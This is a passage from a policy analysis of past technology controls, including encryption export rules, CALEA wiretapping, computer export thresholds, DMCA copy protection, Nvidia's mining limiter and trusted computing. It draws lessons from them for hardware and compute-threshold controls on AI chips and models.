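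Estimates of lost sales came mainly from the companies that wanted the limits lifted. Thirteen of them, including IBM and AT&T, sponsored a study that predicted losses of up to $60 billion in 2000, or 30 per cent of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected that year, according to a newspaper item reproduced in DRG's *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996). The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, later estimated that the government's encryption policy would cost at least $35 billion over five years. Its main author called this the first systematic estimate from outside the technology industry, according to Gillogly's *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (1998). Spread evenly, $35 billion over five years is $7 billion a year, less than an eighth of the companies' highest figure for 2000.

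Even an accurate estimate of lost sales would overstate the loss to the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economic cost is usually a fraction of the lost sales. If companies lost $60 billion in orders but their workers and suppliers produced other things worth $54 billion, the country would be $6 billion poorer. The same report cites estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for the losses from all American export controls. Nobody can check the $60 billion prediction, because the government relaxed the rules just as the year it covered began.

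Foreign companies could supply much of what American ones couldn't. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, argued that foreign products were as good or better, and that American cryptographers had no monopoly on the mathematics. If so, a careful foreign government could get strong encryption despite the export limits. But most people use whatever comes with their software, so the limits probably kept much ordinary foreign traffic easier for the NSA to read. The value of that intelligence is secret, so public estimates cover the costs of the limits but not their main benefit.

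### Bernstein and the right to publish code

The export rules also restricted researchers, because putting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it. Even discussing advanced cryptography at an American conference could count as an export if foreigners were present. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student in California and sued for the right to publish it without a licence.

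A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech. The dissenting judge thought most people used such code to protect their communications, not to express anything. In September the court withdrew its decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the judges could decide it. In February 2000 officials told Bernstein that he could post his code.

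The law drew some odd distinctions between printed and electronic code. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book of encryption code but not a diskette with the same code on it. It reasoned that a foreign user could run the code on the diskette at once but would have to type in the code from the book. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his students, met a similar distinction. An appeals court held in his case in 2000 that source code deserved constitutional protection, but that what the code could do might still justify regulating it.

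### Weak encryption that outlived the rule

When the export controls ended, CCIA (2000), a trade association for computer and communications companies, said its members all believed the controls had weakened electronic security on balance. The association had an interest in the claim, but events fifteen years later supported it.

Many websites still accepted the old export-strength modes, usually because nobody had switched them off. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. Someone able to interfere with a connection could make an up-to-date browser and a website fall back to a 512-bit key of the type once approved for foreigners. (Such keys need more bits than the 40-bit kind because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts.) By then, breaking a 512-bit key of the type FREAK attacked cost about $100 in rented computing. The attacker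 could then read or alter the traffic between the browser and the website.

The FREAK attack exploited a bug in several major browsers. It affected more than a third of the encrypted web servers whose certificates browsers trusted, including those for the White House, the FBI and the NSA. The Logjam attack exploited a weakness in the connection standard itself and affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites.

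Website operators and browser makers paid for the repairs, and visitors, some of them born after the government wrote the rule, bore the risk. Without the export limits, programmers would have had little reason to include such weak modes, and repealing the limits did not remove the modes from software already in use. The people who left them running after they became obsolete share the blame, and nobody has publicly traced large losses to either attack.

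### Interception built into telephone networks

Police used to tap a telephone by attaching wires to the line, and they feared this would stop working as networks became digital. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and the records of whom the suspect called, and to deliver both to an agency with legal authority. The National Research Council counts CALEA among the tools the government used to shape encryption policy.

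The companies operate the system themselves, and one of their employees has to take part in activating each tap. The Act doesn't require them to decrypt messages they have no key for. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt older equipment, and the companies and their customers paid the rest. In 2005 regulators extended the duty to broadband providers and some internet telephone services.

The best-documented abuse of built-in interception happened in Greece, which had its own laws but used equipment with similar functions. Vodafone's Greek network used switches from the Swedish company Ericsson. A software upgrade had enabled the switches to copy calls for the police, but Vodafone hadn't installed the separate system for ordering taps and recording who had ordered them. Intruders installed hidden software that turned on the copying function and sent the copies to prepaid mobile phones.

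From around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005, intruders could listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. Ericsson found the intruders' hidden software only after a change to it disrupted text messages and customers complained. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million, which it contested, and Ericsson about €7 million. No court has established who the intruders were.

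The intruders clearly used a function that existed for lawful interception, but they may not have needed it. People who could secretly rewrite a telephone switch's software might have been able to build their own copying function, though that would have been more work and perhaps easier to notice. The missing management system also mattered, because without it the switch could tap calls without producing the records that could have exposed misuse.

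The American case is less clear. It involves Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers whom the United States links to the Chinese government. In October 2024 newspapers reported that the group had broken into several American telephone companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

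This establishes that the hackers obtained information connected with lawful surveillance, but not that they got in through the interception systems or used them to listen to calls. Officials described more ordinary weaknesses, such as poorly protected administrator accounts and equipment that nobody had updated. Companies keep call records for billing, so the hackers could have stolen those even without CALEA. The surveillance information was a separate loss, because it could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans were watching.

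In December 2024 the same cybersecurity agency advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which the companies carrying them can't read. The next month the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA already required telephone companies to secure their networks. A new majority on the commission withdrew that ruling in November 2025, but CALEA remains in force.

### What lawful interception achieved

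Wiretaps have helped to solve many crimes. American judges authorised 3,194 of them in 2010, mostly in drug cases. By the end of that year they had led to about 4,700 arrests and 800 convictions, with more trials to come. The wiretaps cost roughly $50,000 each on average, or about $160 million in total and $34,000 per arrest. That seems good value if many of those arrested were serious offenders whom the police couldn't have caught otherwise. The figures don't show how many arrests depended on CALEA, because police might have carried out some of the wiretaps without it or used informers and searches instead.

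Police encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 cases, Blaze notes, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He argues that investigators had adapted by obtaining messages or keys from a suspect's computer, where they are often unprotected. European police did something similar in 2020, when they broke into EncroChat, an encrypted telephone service popular with criminals. Europol later counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests.

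Encryption has obstructed more wiretaps since popular messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption. In 2019, American investigators encountered encryption in about 460 of some 3,200 wiretaps and could not decipher it in about 440 of those. These figures exclude wiretaps that investigators never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful. Police therefore have a better argument for built-in access than they had in 2010, although breaking into particular devices remains an alternative.

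### "Keys Under Doormats"

When American and British officials renewed their demands for access to encrypted messages, fifteen computer security specialists, including Blaze, published a general argument against such access. Their paper, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), recalled warnings from the 1990s that investigators would lose their sources. The government then abandoned its attempts to regulate encryption, and agencies found more effective ways to obtain much more data.

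Critics raised three technical objections to built-in access to encrypted messages. First, good systems now delete each session key after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages, whereas an access scheme has to preserve some way of reading them. Second, adding access makes systems more complex and therefore more prone to flaws, especially when thousands of services have to satisfy many governments. Third, whoever stores the access keys becomes a very attractive target, because one break-in could expose everyone's messages.

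Supporters of access reply that companies such as Apple already guard a comparably dangerous key, the one that signs software updates. This shows that a company can protect a powerful secret for years, but a company signs updates only occasionally and under its own control. An access system would have to handle requests every day from many of the United States' roughly 18,000 police agencies, as well as from foreign governments that demanded the same treatment. Abelson and colleagues argued that nobody had produced a safe access system, though they didn't prove that one is impossible. They wanted officials to publish a detailed design for experts to attack before requiring anyone to use it.

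### How well does the comparison fit AI chips?

A location check exposes much less than Clipper would have. Someone who stole Clipper's keys could have decrypted recorded calls, but a landmark server holds only public keys and locations, so the argument in "Keys Under Doormats" about storing access keys barely applies to it. Telemetry is more like the call records that Salt Typhoon took. Those records contain no conversations but still show who knows whom, and power records can similarly reveal a training run.

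The weak export modes of encryption survived until 2015 partly because millions of people ran web servers and many never reviewed their settings. AI chips have far fewer owners, and data centres employ specialists who could install a repair within days. Data centres also replace their chips every few years, so a bad design should disappear sooner than the export modes did. But a flaw can do serious harm even when it affects few machines. The Athens intruders needed to reach only a few switches to listen to a prime minister's calls.

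The biggest difference between Clipper and a chip control is the availability of substitutes. The market rejected Clipper within three years. People who disliked it could download free encryption software, which is why the scheme did little harm and little good. Buyers who distrust a control on Nvidia's chips have few alternatives, so the control is harder to avoid than Clipper was, for lawful owners as well as smugglers.

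Limits on AI models are more like the encryption cases, because people can copy published weights as easily as encryption software. A ban on publishing weights in the United States would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's. The government could argue that source code explains an idea to a human reader, while weights mostly make a machine work. But in his study of Blackwell fingerprints, Will DePue learned a good deal by reading weights, which complicates that argument. No final ruling in Bernstein's case settles the point.

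### Which designs the history counts against

These cases are a stronger argument against remote disablement than against other controls, because it would give outsiders a privileged function, as Clipper and the Greek switches did. The Greek case shows that such a function can be dangerous even when it is left unused. If Nvidia shipped chips with a disablement feature switched off, an intruder might be able to switch it on, and the owner might have no records showing that this had happened.

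A stolen key for issuing run licences wouldn't expose anyone's data, so Clipper is a poor guide to that risk. But a run-licence mechanism could long outlast the law that required it, as the export modes did. If Congress let a licensing requirement lapse after five years, the chips would still need licences until someone changed their firmware. The designers would need to include a tested way to retire the mechanism, and the issuer would have to keep the licensing service running until every lawful owner had retired it on their chips.

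Selling foreigners a deliberately less secure product has the worst record, because the weakness spread to Americans and lasted fifteen years after the rule ended. The word "meaningfully" in the Chip Security Act's cybersecurity safeguard leaves some room to repeat this mistake. Selling foreigners a slower chip doesn't carry the same risk, because slow hardware in one country doesn't make hardware elsewhere easier to attack.

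The same cases give little reason to reject a location check that can only answer queries, uses a published design and keeps few records, but they do give a reason to let outsiders test it first. Blaze could find and publish Clipper's flaw because the NSA lent him the hardware and gave him permission, and he did so while there were still few devices to replace. Nvidia could do the same with Fleet Intelligence by giving independent researchers tracked chips and permission to report what they find.

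## What did performance limits and copy protection cost?

While the United States limited the strength of exported encryption, it also limited the speed of exported computers. Companies later built their own restrictions into music discs, graphics cards and personal computers. Enough time has passed to see whom these controls harmed and which early fears came true.

### Export limits on fast computers

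In 1949, Western governments began coordinating their limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. They were particularly worried about fast computers because these can help a state design nuclear weapons and break codes. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that the controls were simple at first because only a few supercomputers existed and American companies made almost all of them.

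Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they calculated from its design. A computer above the threshold needed an export licence. From 1996 onward, the table shows the limits for China, Russia, India and other countries that worried US officials but weren't under a near-total ban.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
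| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose about 970-fold between 1992 and 2002, doubling roughly once a year. Ordinary computers were also improving quickly, and by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the government had kept its 1996 limits, a Chinese military buyer would have needed an American licence to buy an ordinary office PC.

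Raising the threshold couldn't stop buyers from linking several slower machines into a cluster. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold was 28,000. Computer experts in government and industry told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated measure, partly because it didn't account for clustering.

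The limits still had some value after clusters appeared, because clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The State Department thought clustering had made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster couldn't match a single fast machine. The limits probably slowed buyers who lacked skilled staff more than they slowed Chinese or Russian weapons laboratories.

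The government often raised the threshold on weak evidence. It justified the 2002 increase by predicting that computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which wanted the threshold raised. GAO checked with the ten companies the government had named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine (*More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*, 2002). GAO had also found the January 2001 increase poorly justified (*Inadequate Justification for Relaxation of Computer Controls*, 2001).

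Computers can still be dangerous after they become widely available. In 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency judged that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. A year later the export licence threshold was 19 times that level. Raising it may have been sensible if the US could no longer keep such machines out of China, but the higher threshold didn't mean they had become less useful for designing weapons.

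Outdated limits also wasted inspectors' time. A 1997 law required American officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to China and similar destinations. The checks had a purpose, since Russia had evaded the licence rules to put 16 IBM computers in a nuclear weapons laboratory. But by January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, and China controlled the schedule for visits there. Some of the unchecked machines were no longer fast enough to need a licence, so visiting them would take time that inspectors could have spent on newer ones.

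By the early 2000s the limits seem to have cost exporters little. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved 15. In 2004 the United States exported $780 million of computers and parts to China, about 3 per cent of the industry's total exports. These figures follow years of loosening, so they don't measure what the 1992 limit would have cost if it had stayed in force. Foreign competitors bore some of the remaining cost. When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for its partners, their agreed threshold was still 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage.

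In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and threshold. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO again found the official justification incomplete.

The November 2026 rule on AI chips handles clustering better, because it counts linked data centres together. But its threshold is also a fixed number, equal to about 760 H100s or about 330 B200s, so it will cover smaller orders as chips improve. The history supports setting a review date for such a number in advance and removing obsolete chips from the list for physical checks, even if officials keep them on a register.

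### Thresholds in training compute

The European Union uses a similar limit for AI models, based on the number of operations used in training rather than the speed of a machine. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

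The price of reaching the threshold falls as hardware improves. An H100 that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency would need

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million hours,

which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A chip 2.3 times as fast at the same rent would do it for about $6 million. A limit meant for a few very large companies can therefore come to include much smaller ones.

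Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, criticised limits based on training compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and shifting quickly, because better data and methods can make a small model outperform a larger one. She wanted thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

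Events soon supported part of her argument. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, performed nearly as well as the leading models of the time. Its published figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU threshold. Developers had also begun to improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when it can make many attempts. No existing law with a training threshold attaches duties to this computing done after training.

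Training compute is still a useful measure despite Hooker's critique, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The most capable models have also generally used a lot of computing. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonably good way to choose which models to examine first, provided that regulators can also act on dangerous models below it.

Keeping the threshold current is harder. Ansari notes that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a new threshold of 10²⁶ would soon be as outdated as the present one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower figure and 81 above the higher. If the EU raised its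 threshold tenfold, it could still have more than twice as many models to supervise in 2028 as it had in 2025.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no timetable. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

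Amendments to the Act in July delayed many duties but not those for the largest models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. In September *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. An outdated threshold does less harm here than it did to computer exporters, because developers who cross it take on extra duties, whereas exporters needed permission to sell. But the developer of an unremarkable model would still have to pay for the paperwork, and the regulator would have less time for the models that matter most.

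### Copy protection and security research

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) made it illegal to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, even for people who did not intend to make unlawful copies. Congress exempted some encryption research and security testing under narrow conditions. Vipra compares controls on AI chips with these locks because both let a supplier or another outsider decide how people may use something they have bought.

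A dispute over music showed how little protection researchers had. In September 2000 an industry group called the Secure Digital Music Initiative invited the public to attack its experimental watermarks. These were faint signals in a recording that would control whether a player could copy it. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that defeated several of them. The team gave up its chance of prize money, which would have required secrecy, and prepared a conference paper.

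In April 2001 the group warned Felten in a letter that publishing the paper could lead to legal action under the DMCA. His team withdrew the paper. Felten sued in June for the right to publish, the industry said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented its work in August. A judge dismissed the case that November. The threat delayed this paper by only four months, but nobody knows how many other researchers chose a safer subject.

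In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs with copy protection that installed itself on Windows computers. One of the programs, XCP, hid its own files from the computer's owner and from security software. It also hid any other file with a certain kind of name, and criminals soon used this to conceal their own programs. The tool Sony BMG first offered for removing XCP created another security hole.

Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, exposed XCP on 31 October 2005. Alex Halderman, one of Felten's students, had already found security flaws in software on Sony BMG's discs, but had spent several weeks consulting lawyers about the DMCA before publishing. The delay left CD buyers' computers exposed for longer. Shops had sold about 2 million of the discs before Sony BMG recalled them. The company later agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for damage to their computers.

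The law improved slowly, through exemptions that the US Copyright Office considers every three years. In 2006 it granted one for testing CDs that created security flaws, too late for the people who had bought Sony BMG's discs. In 2015 it approved a much broader exemption for good-faith security research on consumer devices, most of which took effect a year later, and in 2018 it removed the limits on the types of device. In the DMCA's defence, Congress had allowed for such adjustments from the start, but researchers waited 18 years for an exemption that covered most of their work.

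The exemption would probably let a researcher who owns an AI chip examine its firmware for flaws. It would help much less with a model that runs on a company's servers. In October 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harms. The Office found that the main obstacle to such testing was the companies' control over accounts and access, which an exemption from copyright law can't remove. A safe harbour in the rules for model access would address that obstacle directly.

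The evidence that copy protection reduced piracy is mixed. Revenue from recorded music in the United States fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2010 despite the locks, though it might have fallen further without them. A better test came when record companies stopped locking the songs they sold online. Zhang (2018), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, found that removing the locks increased digital sales by about 10 per cent, and by about 30 per cent for less popular albums. Paying customers had apparently bought less because they disliked the restrictions.

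In video games, by contrast, copy protection appears to have preserved revenue. *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games* (Volckmann, 2024) examines games protected by a program called Denuvo. Games whose protection was broken very soon after release lost about 20 per cent of their revenue on average, while those whose protection lasted at least 12 weeks had no average loss. Most of a game's sales come early, so protection that eventually fails can still pay for itself. Safeguards on a new AI model may also be worthwhile even if they eventually fail.

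### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 owners of graphics cards could earn a cryptocurrency called ether by running repetitive calculations, known as mining. Miners bought so many cards that people who wanted them for games struggled to find any. In February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 at $329, with software and firmware that detected ether mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia extended the limit to other new cards in May.

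Nvidia said it wanted cards to reach gamers, but it also had a commercial interest. It launched separate processors for miners at the same time and sold about $550 million of them over the financial year. These had no display outputs, so miners couldn't later sell them to gamers and undercut Nvidia's new cards.

Halving the speed could more than double the time a miner needed to recover the price of a card. Suppose a card cost $700, earned $4 a day and used $0.50 of electricity. It would pay for itself in

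700 ÷ (4 − 0.50) = 200 days.

With half the income and the same electricity bill, it would take about 467 days. The limit should therefore have reduced what miners were willing to pay. It also made the product less valuable to some gamers, because a student who played in the evening and mined overnight earned half as much from mining.

It is impossible to tell from prices alone how much the limit helped gamers, because larger changes were also affecting the market. Cards still sold for well above list price during 2021, when chips were scarce and many people were buying computers because of the pandemic. Miners could also switch to older cards without the limit, or to other currencies. Prices fell in 2022 as ether lost most of its value and supply improved, and that September the Ethereum network stopped using mining altogether.

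Nvidia was the first to undo the limit. In March 2021, less than three weeks after the launch, it published a test version of its software containing code for internal use that removed the restriction on some RTX 3060 cards. Nvidia withdrew the file, but people had already copied it. It later shipped revised cards that needed newer software, but this didn't affect the cards it had already sold. Outsiders gradually found ways round the limit on other models, and by May 2022 miners could restore full speed with widely available programs.

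In February 2022 hackers stole a large amount of data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining. They also released two of its old certificates for signing software, which other criminals used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. The theft might well have happened without the mining limit, since the group attacked several other companies for money. The theft shows that a leading chipmaker can lose signing credentials, though these certificates signed Windows software, not the firmware inside its chips.

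A run licence for AI chips would be vulnerable to the same kind of mistake, because one wrongly signed file could unlock every chip that accepts it. Requiring two people to approve each release and making chips refuse older firmware would both reduce the risk. The comparison is imperfect, because huge numbers of miners had the cards at home and had a reason to defeat the restriction, while most data centres would risk prosecution and the loss of their chip supply if they tried. Smugglers already accept those risks, so an accidental release would help them most.

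### Trusted computing

In 1999 Intel, IBM, Microsoft and other companies formed an alliance to put a security chip in personal computers. The chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores secret keys and records a fingerprint of each program that runs as the computer starts. It can then attest to those fingerprints, much as AI chips now attest to their firmware.

Critics feared that owners would lose control of their machines. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned in a widely read 2002 FAQ that companies could use the technology to lock documents to their own software, shut out competitors and delete material remotely. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing".

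Most of this didn't happen on personal computers. Microsoft abandoned most of its original plan, and the TPM became best known for protecting the keys to encrypted disks, which makes a stolen laptop much less useful to the thief. From 2012, new Windows computers also came with secure boot, which blocks software that lacks a trusted signature from starting. This makes it harder for an attacker to load malicious code before the computer's defences are running.

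How much secure boot restricts owners depends on who controls the keys. For that generation, Microsoft required manufacturers to let owners of ordinary PCs turn secure boot off or add their own keys, but to prevent owners of Windows tablets with Arm processors from turning it off. The tablets sold badly, but phones have similar restrictions. An iPhone starts only software that Apple has signed, and Apple made its own App Store the only general source of apps until EU law forced it to allow others in 2024. Some banking apps on Android phones won't run if the owner has replaced the operating system, even with one designed to be more secure.

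Some PC owners have still become dependent on Microsoft. Most machines trust its key by default, so developers of the free operating system Linux usually ask Microsoft to sign a small program that starts their software. In August 2024 a Microsoft security update stopped Linux from starting on some computers that had both Windows and Linux installed. The owners had done nothing wrong, and although they could fix the problem by changing their settings, many needed help.

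The security chip also made older computers obsolete sooner. Windows 11 officially requires a recent TPM and processor, and Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025. In 2023, the research company Canalys estimated that about 240 million PCs could become waste as a result. That is an upper estimate, because owners could get extra updates for a time, switch to Linux or keep using Windows 10 at some risk.

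The security gains are real but hard to measure because failed attacks often leave no record. Secure boot has also had serious failures. In 2023 researchers found criminals selling BlackLotus, malicious software that could bypass it on fully updated Windows 11 machines. A year later the security company Binarly reported that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of device models that relied on a test key labelled as not to be trusted.

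There is better data on phones. In September 2013 Apple added a lock that stops a thief from reactivating a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. City officials reported that iPhone thefts fell over the next year by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco. Other policing may explain part of the fall, and phone theft in London rose sharply again in the 2020s as gangs shipped phones abroad for resale or parts. The early results are still a fair argument for controls that make stolen or diverted hardware less valuable. But an iPhone's owner holds the password, whereas a government or chipmaker would hold the key to a disabled AI chip.

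PC owners' right to replace the keys or switch off enforcement prevented much of the lock-in. A location check is compatible with that right because it needs a trustworthy signature from the chip and no control over other software, but a run licence is not, because a smuggler could use the right to escape it. AI chips that can't prove their identity could also become obsolete early, as PCs did, if customers or regulators began to reject them. Owners of Nvidia's Hopper chips would be the first to lose out, because the company's Fleet Intelligence can't cryptographically verify those chips.

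### The four cases compared

The table lists a side effect as foreseen if experts or officials had warned of it before or soon after the control began. For the computer limits, a Stanford University study had warned the government in 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export control.

| Control | Main side effect | Who bore it | Foreseen? | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits on fast computers | Licences and checks for machines that had become ordinary | Exporters, foreign buyers and inspectors | Yes | Applies to chip thresholds and to training thresholds for models |
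| Copy protection and the DMCA | Delayed research and insecure computers | Researchers and people who bought CDs | Partly: Congress exempted some research, but too narrowly | Applies to model access, and to chips if owners can't test the firmware |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Slower cards for lawful owners, with no clear relief on prices | Owners who also mined | Evasion was; Nvidia's own release of the unlocking code wasn't | Applies to run licences and other limits on how people use a chip |
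| Trusted computing | Dependence on a few key holders, and computers discarded early | Device owners and makers of rival software | Dependence was; early disposal mostly wasn't | Applies to chips, especially if buyers can't replace the keys |
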